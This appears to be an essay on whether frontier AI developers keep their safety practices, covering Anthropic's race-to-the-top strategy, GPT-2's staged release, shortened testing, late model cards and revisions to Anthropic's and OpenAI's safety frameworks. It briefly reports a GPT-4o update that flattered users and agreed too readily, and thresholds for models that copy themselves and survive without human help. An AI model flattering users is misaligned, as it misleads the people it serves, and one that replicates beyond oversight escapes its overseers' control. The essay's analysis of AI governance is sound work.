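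When Amodei worked at OpenAI, its Charter already included the claim that a safety-minded developer must stay at the frontier, and he and his colleagues kept that claim when they left. Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that its meaning at the company has changed. At first, according to Zarkesh, Anthropic was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors, as desirable.

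Amodei gave his reasons in October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can succeed while building AI responsibly, so others have to match it. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. Customers, officials and recruits have less reason to care how a developer that trails the leaders tests its models.

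Calvin had listed conduct that seemed to contradict this aim, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded by listing decisions that had cost the company money. It had supported California's SB 53, blocked many biology questions to prevent misuse, delayed the release of its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's examples better, but described the large computing deals as ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

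There is also the practical argument that a developer with a large lead can stop to work on safety without being overtaken. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is pursuing this strategy, and grants that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' practices. But CA23 estimates that Anthropic's lead will be less than a month when it needs to stop, which is little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years.

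### When confidence in one's own caution becomes a reason for risk

Zarkesh joined in October 2024 and left about three months before he published his letter. He believes Anthropic's founders were sincere, and thinks their sincerity contributed to the problem. People who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify compromises on safety.

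Some invented figures show how the reasoning works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI first and 20 per cent if a rival does, and Anthropic has a 40 per cent chance of being first. The overall risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

Anthropic could shorten its tests, which would raise the risk from its own AI to 12 per cent but increase its chance of being first, to 60 per cent. The overall risk would fall to 15.2 per cent, so a careful person might approve. But that case depends on a low opinion of the rival's safety. If the rival's AI carried a risk of only 12 per cent, the same shortcut would raise the overall risk from 11.2 to 12 per cent.

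Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep that opinion low. The more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own acceleration. He says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left and spoken to people at other laboratories. The calculation also assumes that the rival does not respond. If the rival distrusts Anthropic equally and takes a matching shortcut, the chances of being first return to 40 and 60 per cent, and the overall risk rises to 18 per cent (0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 22%).

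*Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) reaches a similar view from outside the company. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the American government. Writing in June 2026, days after Anthropic was forced to withdraw its models, he asked why a company that called a model too dangerous for the public would release a version of it two months later and then fight a government that was restricting it. A former employee described the attitude similarly to The Washington Post, as a belief that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

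Thompson's article also gives a reason to doubt that the belief causes the behaviour. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that open-source developers then imitate. A company in that position needs to sell its best models quickly, whatever its founders think about safety. Anthropic's belief may mainly help its staff feel comfortable with what competition would have made them do anyway.

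Cases where caution and profit conflicted are more informative. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying the first stage of training its next frontier model, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and bringing outside evaluators into the company. Anthropic would not have made these decisions if its beliefs justified every profitable choice. But the decisions came during intense public criticism, and Zarkesh still thinks Anthropic set a very high bar for any decision that risked falling behind.

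In the post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares leaves open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. He argues that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it necessary. By that standard, a developer should judge itself partly by how hard it works for an agreement that would let every company slow down, even if it would lose its lead.

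### Should safety-minded people join?

If careful researchers refuse to work for frontier developers, the companies will hire less careful ones. An employee can test unreleased models, learn of results that outsiders never see, and object before a launch. In Schneider's terms, each cautious recruit also makes the company a little more attractive to the next. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

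The argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. A researcher who improves tests for dangerous behaviour mostly adds to safety, while an engineer who makes training faster also helps the company advance, no matter how worried she is about the result. Samin complains that a safety message attracts both kinds of people, so a company's reputation for caution makes it more capable.

Pay is another difficulty, because an employee with shares may lose a lot of money by concluding that a model is unsafe. Carlsmith planned to keep his finances comfortable even if he left or the shares lost their value, but he still saw a risk of "distorting incentives". On a LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all when his work might require him to judge whether further training was safe. Refusing equity would remove the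 financial conflict but not the one Zarkesh describes, in which a person's pride in their work depends on the company doing good.

### Applying the three tests

Common incentives explain well why all five companies came to depend on a wealthy parent or outside investors. The companies differ more in the legal protections they have for their missions. OpenAI and Anthropic kept governing bodies with a duty to the mission, DeepMind's founders tried to get one and failed, and xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation. These legal differences follow the founders' early aims and bargains quite closely, but nobody has published comparable evidence on what the first employees at all five companies believed or how they handled doubtful test results.

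OpenAI was set up as a non-profit in 2015 to free its researchers from the need to earn a return. The non-profit outlasted that purpose, more for legal reasons than out of habit. By the time the company restructured in 2025, many of the people and most of the incentives had changed, but the original legal choice still limited its leaders, who had to satisfy two state attorneys general.

Anthropic's belief in staying at the frontier has also survived changes in the reasons for it. It would probably have survived whatever the company's early history, because investors and customers reward a company for leading. Habit could also have played a part, since people who had truly depended on the first reason might have reconsidered when it changed. Anthropic's early caution about advancing capabilities is a better test of whether early beliefs last, because competition worked against it, and by Zarkesh's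 account that caution gave way.

Two cases give firmer evidence because they show how hard it was to abandon a practice. xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation with little visible resistance, so the status had hardly become part of the company. At OpenAI, a group that included senior researchers left after the company turned towards commercial work, much as long-serving employees left the firms in the Stanford study that changed their model. Personal conflict also contributed to the OpenAI departures, and the two causes can't be separated on the evidence of one group leaving.

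Anthropic is harder to judge. Zarkesh says that few people leave, which could mean that staff still share the founders' values, that they are waiting to sell their shares, or that most have only just arrived. The Stanford researchers could separate founders' lasting influence from that of current leaders at firms with a new chief executive, but nobody can do so at Anthropic, because its founders still run it and the person who set its original culture still addresses the whole staff twice a month.

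## Did early release practices set the pattern for later ones?

Employees learn what a normal launch looks like mainly from earlier launches. If they copy those precedents, a company's first releases should help predict its later ones. The best-documented early precedent dates from 2019, when several of Anthropic's future founders still worked at OpenAI.

### GPT-2, released in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The authors, who included Dario and Daniela Amodei, called the decision to withhold it an experiment and admitted they were not sure it was right. OpenAI released larger versions over the next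 nine months. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Fear of misuse; time to discuss what researchers should publish |
| May | 355 million | Less risky than the full model; many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Research with outside partners; minimal evidence of misuse |
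| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse; text only slightly more convincing than before |

This approach is called staged release: making a model available in steps, to few users or in weaker versions first, and watching the effects. OpenAI seems to have developed it as it went. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged plan as a revision made in May. Yet OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents the February release as the first stage of a process the company had chosen.

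Outside partners studied the models between release steps. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, and the average score out of 10 rose from 6.07 for the May model to 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish. A terrorism research centre, however, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on. But by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, so withholding it protected the public less and less.

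Some researchers dismissed OpenAI's limited release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics. EFF also feared that other private laboratories would come to see publishing less as acceptable. Laboratories did publish less, though probably more to protect commercial secrets than because of GPT-2. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety.

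Several organisations copied the staged approach in 2019. The start-up AI21 Labs, for example, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what others had made public.

### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently from GPT-2. In June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers send text to it through an API, an interface that connects one program to another. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for research, most small businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's weights after releasing them.

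OpenAI reviewed each proposed application before it could go live, and ended the waiting list in November 2021. It still widened access in steps, but the steps now determined who could use the model rather than how large a version they received. This kind of control is also more reliable than staging the release of a model's weights, which can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that the start-up Stability AI tried to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

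The experience gave OpenAI its best argument for releasing models early, because it taught staff things they could hardly have learned without real users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, such as promoting dubious medical products. The company had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers to hinder propaganda, then found in a trial that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules.

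### Two chatbots in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Dario Amodei feared that launching it would start a race to build more dangerous systems. Claude reached the public in March 2023. In *Inside Anthropic* (TIME, 2024), Perrigo estimates that waiting probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told him he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, Amodei said the delay had probably gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic had probably ceded the lead in consumer AI.

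All these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were thinking in 2022. A company of about 50 people may also have doubted that it could run a popular product. Still, Anthropic gave up more than most companies do for a stated value, because it already had a working chatbot and could have released it first.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, executives told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot ready in two weeks. GPT-4 was nearly finished, but some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 came out, and they also wanted user feedback. Forbes, as quoted in Willison (2025), gives a slightly different account, in which Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on more specialised products, then revived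 it when those failed to catch on inside the company.

OpenAI's executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT, according to an interview with the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. The company already sold developers access to closely related models. But nobody seems to have regarded ChatGPT as a major release. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. In a staff betting pool, the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users, but ChatGPT had a million within five days.

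According to the same Atlantic report, word had spread within OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic may have added to the pressure on OpenAI just by building Claude, even though it kept the model private. Amodei's restraint could then have delayed the race by less than he hoped.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. It explained the reasoning more fully in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. It argued that if each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It also argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt, which it would not have if a laboratory developed its systems in secret and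 then released a very powerful one.

OpenAI presented its caution over GPT-2 as a product of its older view. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that GPT-2's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because the company had released the model gradually and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He thought the new account implied that anyone with a concern needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI's leaders were now citing GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution, so an early precedent influences later decisions partly through how people interpret it.

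MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, made a similar complaint about the burden of proof in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025). It argued that a company which says it might cause human extinction must show that it will not, instead of treating uncertainty as a reason to continue. In its post, OpenAI considers models whose risks are unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It promises to work hard to reduce those risks "so that the benefits of the model can be realized", perhaps by limiting access to trusted users or by releasing tools that the AI has developed, but it does not discuss abandoning such a model.

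A run of harmless releases is weak evidence of safety, as the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger were. If a company has released ten models without a disaster, and each carried the same independent risk *p*, the chance of that record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 26 per cent. At the 95 per cent level, the ten releases rule out only risks above about one in four per release. The record is even weaker evidence if the eleventh model differs greatly from the others. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Nolan that learning from releases works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would all be so similar. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if AI improves exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

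The doctrine is strongest for misuse that is common, visible and reversible, like the fake medical advertisements that people wrote with GPT-3, and much weaker for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time. How the company responds to a serious danger shows whether the doctrine makes release the default. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, then began rolling it out within a week of rating it Critical for cybersecurity. New safeguards may have justified the release, which the danger delayed but did not prevent.

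### Shorter tests

OpenAI gave testers up to six months with GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. A person familiar with the work said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central.

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its main tests for catastrophic risk into one week, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

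The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate its reasoning model o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources blamed the shorter schedule on the company's wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats one tester's description of the schedule as "reckless".

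These figures are not quite comparable. GPT-4 was a large advance on its predecessor, so it may have needed longer testing. OpenAI had also automated many of its tests by 2025, so a week of testing then could cover more than a week in 2022. "Up to six months" is the longest period anyone had, while "days" may be the shortest. But automation helps mainly with dangers that people already know how to test for, and people found some of GPT-4's dangers by exploring the model for weeks. OpenAI evidently did not keep to its early practice of long testing once rivals were releasing comparable models.

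### Warnings before two launches

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board was supposed to approve such tests of powerful new models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

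Nobody has reported any serious harm from the Indian test. Normalisation of deviance typically starts this way, but one skipped review does not establish a habit, and Microsoft, not OpenAI, skipped it. The board's response matters more for OpenAI's culture. If Kokotajlo is right, staff at both companies learned that launching without approval had no consequences.

OpenAI itself described a different failure in two posts about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, and the company began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. Before the launch, automated tests had looked good and a small user trial had suggested that people liked the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and its managers launched the update because of the positive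 results, a decision the company later called wrong.

OpenAI noticed the fault within days, reversed the update and published an unusually frank explanation, which defenders of iterative deployment can cite in its favor. But OpenAI's own testers had already told it part of what it learned from hundreds of millions of users. The users' approval was also poor evidence, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI promised to let qualitative doubts like the testers' block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

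### Late system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a short "model card" describing each model's uses and limits. OpenAI published one with GPT-2 and a much longer system card with GPT-4 in 2023. By 2024 most leading developers had published a similar document with a major model, although no law required it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and published a brief one 22 days later. The company said that the first release was experimental, but anyone could already use the model. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card 42 days later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the company for not publishing one.

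Google helped invent model cards but still published its own late, so a company's history predicts little here. xAI took almost twice as long as Google to publish. This could be because it had no tradition of publishing model cards or because it was trying hardest to catch up with competitors. Public criticism may have sped up publication of the late cards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish some of the same information at launch, so publishing a card on time is no longer much evidence of a company's habits.

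### Meta's open weights

Meta took the opposite course from OpenAI. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July it let almost anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

Meta could not have used staged release in OpenAI's later sense, because it could not withdraw a model once people had downloaded it. Each open release also attracted developers who expected the next model to be open, which should have made it harder for Meta to stop. Meta nevertheless stopped, at least for its best models, in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, and the company said it hoped to open later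 versions.

OpenAI had moved partway towards Meta's old position. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, while keeping stronger models behind its API. Google and xAI also offered some weights for download and reserved their best models for customers. Companies with different traditions had settled on much the same arrangement, which lets them charge for their best models and attract developers with the rest.

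### Restricted access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, much as OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would not offer it to the public. Instead it gave access to a group of large technology and security companies, and to about forty other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Some critics suspected that the decision was marketing, as critics of OpenAI had, and others suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power.

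The Mythos arrangement improved on GPT-2's in one respect, because it fitted the comparison with security researchers, who keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. EFF had rejected that comparison for GPT-2 on the grounds that OpenAI in 2019 could not name anyone who would use the delay to fix the problem, since no software update protects readers from fake news.

Anthropic loosened the restriction about two months later, when it released a version to the public with added safeguards. By November, it had made offering both a public and a restricted version its standing practice. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do research in those fields can apply for Mythos.

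Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic, so they took part in all three decisions to hold back a model, in 2019, 2022 and 2026, at two companies. This is some of the best evidence that a release practice can persist because people take it with them to a new company. However, Clark did not simply repeat the old reasoning. In a 2024 reflection quoted by Willison (2024), he warned against using "imagined future risks" to justify present policy. When it held back Mythos, Anthropic could point to real flaws that the model had already found.

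### Which practices lasted

The most durable practice has been to keep the best models on the company's own computers. OpenAI adopted it in 2020 partly for safety, but it also brings in revenue and hides the technology from rivals. Those reasons still apply, so the practice's survival doesn't show that it would have lasted without them. Companies have used gradual access less consistently. OpenAI dropped it for ChatGPT, but both OpenAI and Anthropic use it again for models with dangerous capabilities.

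Commercial pressure reversed or weakened several other habits, including OpenAI's long tests, Meta's openness and Anthropic's reluctance to go first. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to Amodei, Anthropic would not survive as a business if it held back while others competed. At the time, the four leading developers were each releasing a model every couple of months. Shared incentives explain the pace of releases better than each developer's history does.

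The causes of the restrictions on the most dangerous models are harder to identify. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered a version of its own model with fewer restrictions on security work, but only to vetted specialists. Competition for customers would not by itself lead both companies to turn most customers away. Their models had become dangerous in similar ways at about the same time, and both companies feared being blamed for a serious attack. Anthropic's history may explain why it acted first. In 2022 it had also made the costlier choice by delaying Claude's release, when no outsider knew enough about the model to press it to wait.

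## Do written safety commitments hold when they become costly?

A company can let a practice such as lengthy testing lapse without announcing it, but dropping a published commitment is harder to hide because outsiders can compare the new text with the old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each issued several versions of their frontier safety frameworks since 2023. Over the same period, their models came close enough to the dangerous capability levels described in those documents that some of the commitments became burdensome.

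### How a company can bind its later self

A promise makes it harder for a company to change course, partly because customers, officials and recruits who relied on it may hold a reversal against the company. A voluntary framework, like a compulsory one, also gives the staff who run it a reason to defend it. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy was intended as a "forcing function" on its own staff, who would build safeguards sooner if a launch required them. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy. Once they have, a company that weakens its own version can no longer use the excuse that nobody else has such a policy.

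However, a company can rewrite its own safety commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making a commitment it could not undo. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Its leaders can do so whenever the board agrees.

Suppose that openly breaking a promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost staff and customers, while rewriting it first, with reasons, would cost $300 million. The company will keep the promise if that means a delay costing $200 million, but will rewrite it if the delay would cost $500 million. It will keep the promise only while doing so costs less than the cheapest alternative, and rewriting becomes cheaper once a rival has rewritten a similar promise.

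### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's models were then at Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety measures for their level. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government.

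Anthropic made two other promises that limited its later choices. It promised to write the Level 4 measures before it reached Level 3, and repeated this in its announcement. It also said it would not treat rivals' release of dangerous models as a reason to relax its standards, since that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The policy did make an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI, when Anthropic might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

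Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, as recorded in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Signs of self-replication lead to further study, not automatically to stricter safeguards; full assessments every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
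| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; no unilateral commitment to pause; regular risk reports, public goals and some outside review |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; Anthropic may pause even when nothing obliges it to |
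| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |

Anthropic's change of its testing interval from three months to six shows how hard it is to interpret a revision. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then doubled the interval, arguing that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. That reason is sensible, and a company that wanted to hide its lapses would not have published them, but the longer interval also made the rule easier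 to keep.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The clearest case of a framework commitment that held came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had written the condition for activating them 20 months earlier. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security for the model's weights.

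Anthropic had also loosened the commitment shortly before it activated Level 3. On 31 March, 52 days before the activation, it dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. On 14 May, eight days before, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that Level 3 security must stop. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but Anthropic adopted the argument just as it had to meet the standard.

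Anthropic later said that it had put the Level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Activating them is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would have kept a promise that threatened its position at the frontier.

### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a February 2026 rewrite, still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The rewrite replaced this with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone.

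The company gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Slow government action.** Anthropic had hoped that models reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but Washington was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
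- **Requirements beyond one company's means.** The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

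Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has adequate safety measures, it must match those measures before it proceeds. Neither duty applies when a competitor without adequate safety measures is close behind. That may be the usual case, since Dario Amodei has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case, and its board and trust must explicitly approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

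Nathan Calvin listed the revision among his complaints against Anthropic, saying it abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told TIME that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

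Calvin also complained that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document covering its legal duties, contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. If California can fine Anthropic only for breaking promises in that document, the stricter promises in the scaling policy still depend on the company choosing to keep them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again defends the "race to the top", the idea that rivals follow a careful company's example. This is hard to reconcile with giving up a promise of restraint because rivals may not follow it. The two positions are compatible if only practices that require little sacrifice spread. A rival may adopt a reporting rule to attract a few good researchers, but it is unlikely to stop training its next model for them.

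### A delay that no promise required

The revised policy was soon tested over its threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if, among other conditions, AI capabilities improve in one year as much as they otherwise would have in two, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models rather than by its current ones.

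Under the 2025 policy, crossing such a threshold would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready or stop. Under the 2026 policy, it mainly required the company to report and accept outside review. Amodei still announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

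Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Amodei said they would make up some, though far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference matches the two lists in the policy, with a modest step for Anthropic alone and a larger one for all developers.

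Anthropic thus delayed a model after giving up its promise to do so. A company can weaken its written commitments and still act cautiously, and its values may matter more than its pledges. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less to rely on than a promised one. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but only Anthropic would know when its leaders had reached that conclusion.

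### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta version, in December 2023. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

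The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework removed the two lower ratings and replaced the rule about scores with a judgement on whether safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as part of the framework and said it would handle it through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had narrowed an earlier commitment to test specially trained versions of its models and had not included this in its list of changes.

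The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose that four companies' safeguards each block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and one company then releases a model that blocks only 60. The other three could lower their figure to 65 and still be more protective than that company. At each of them, 35 of every 100 dangerous requests would then succeed, up from 5. Each could argue that it had added little risk, because anyone it refused could have gone to the rival. They may be right, but if the rival later withdrew its model, the public would be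 left with three companies whose safeguards were much worse than before. OpenAI's conditions could prevent this if staff applied them strictly, and its promise to announce any use of the clause publicly at least lets outsiders know when that happens.

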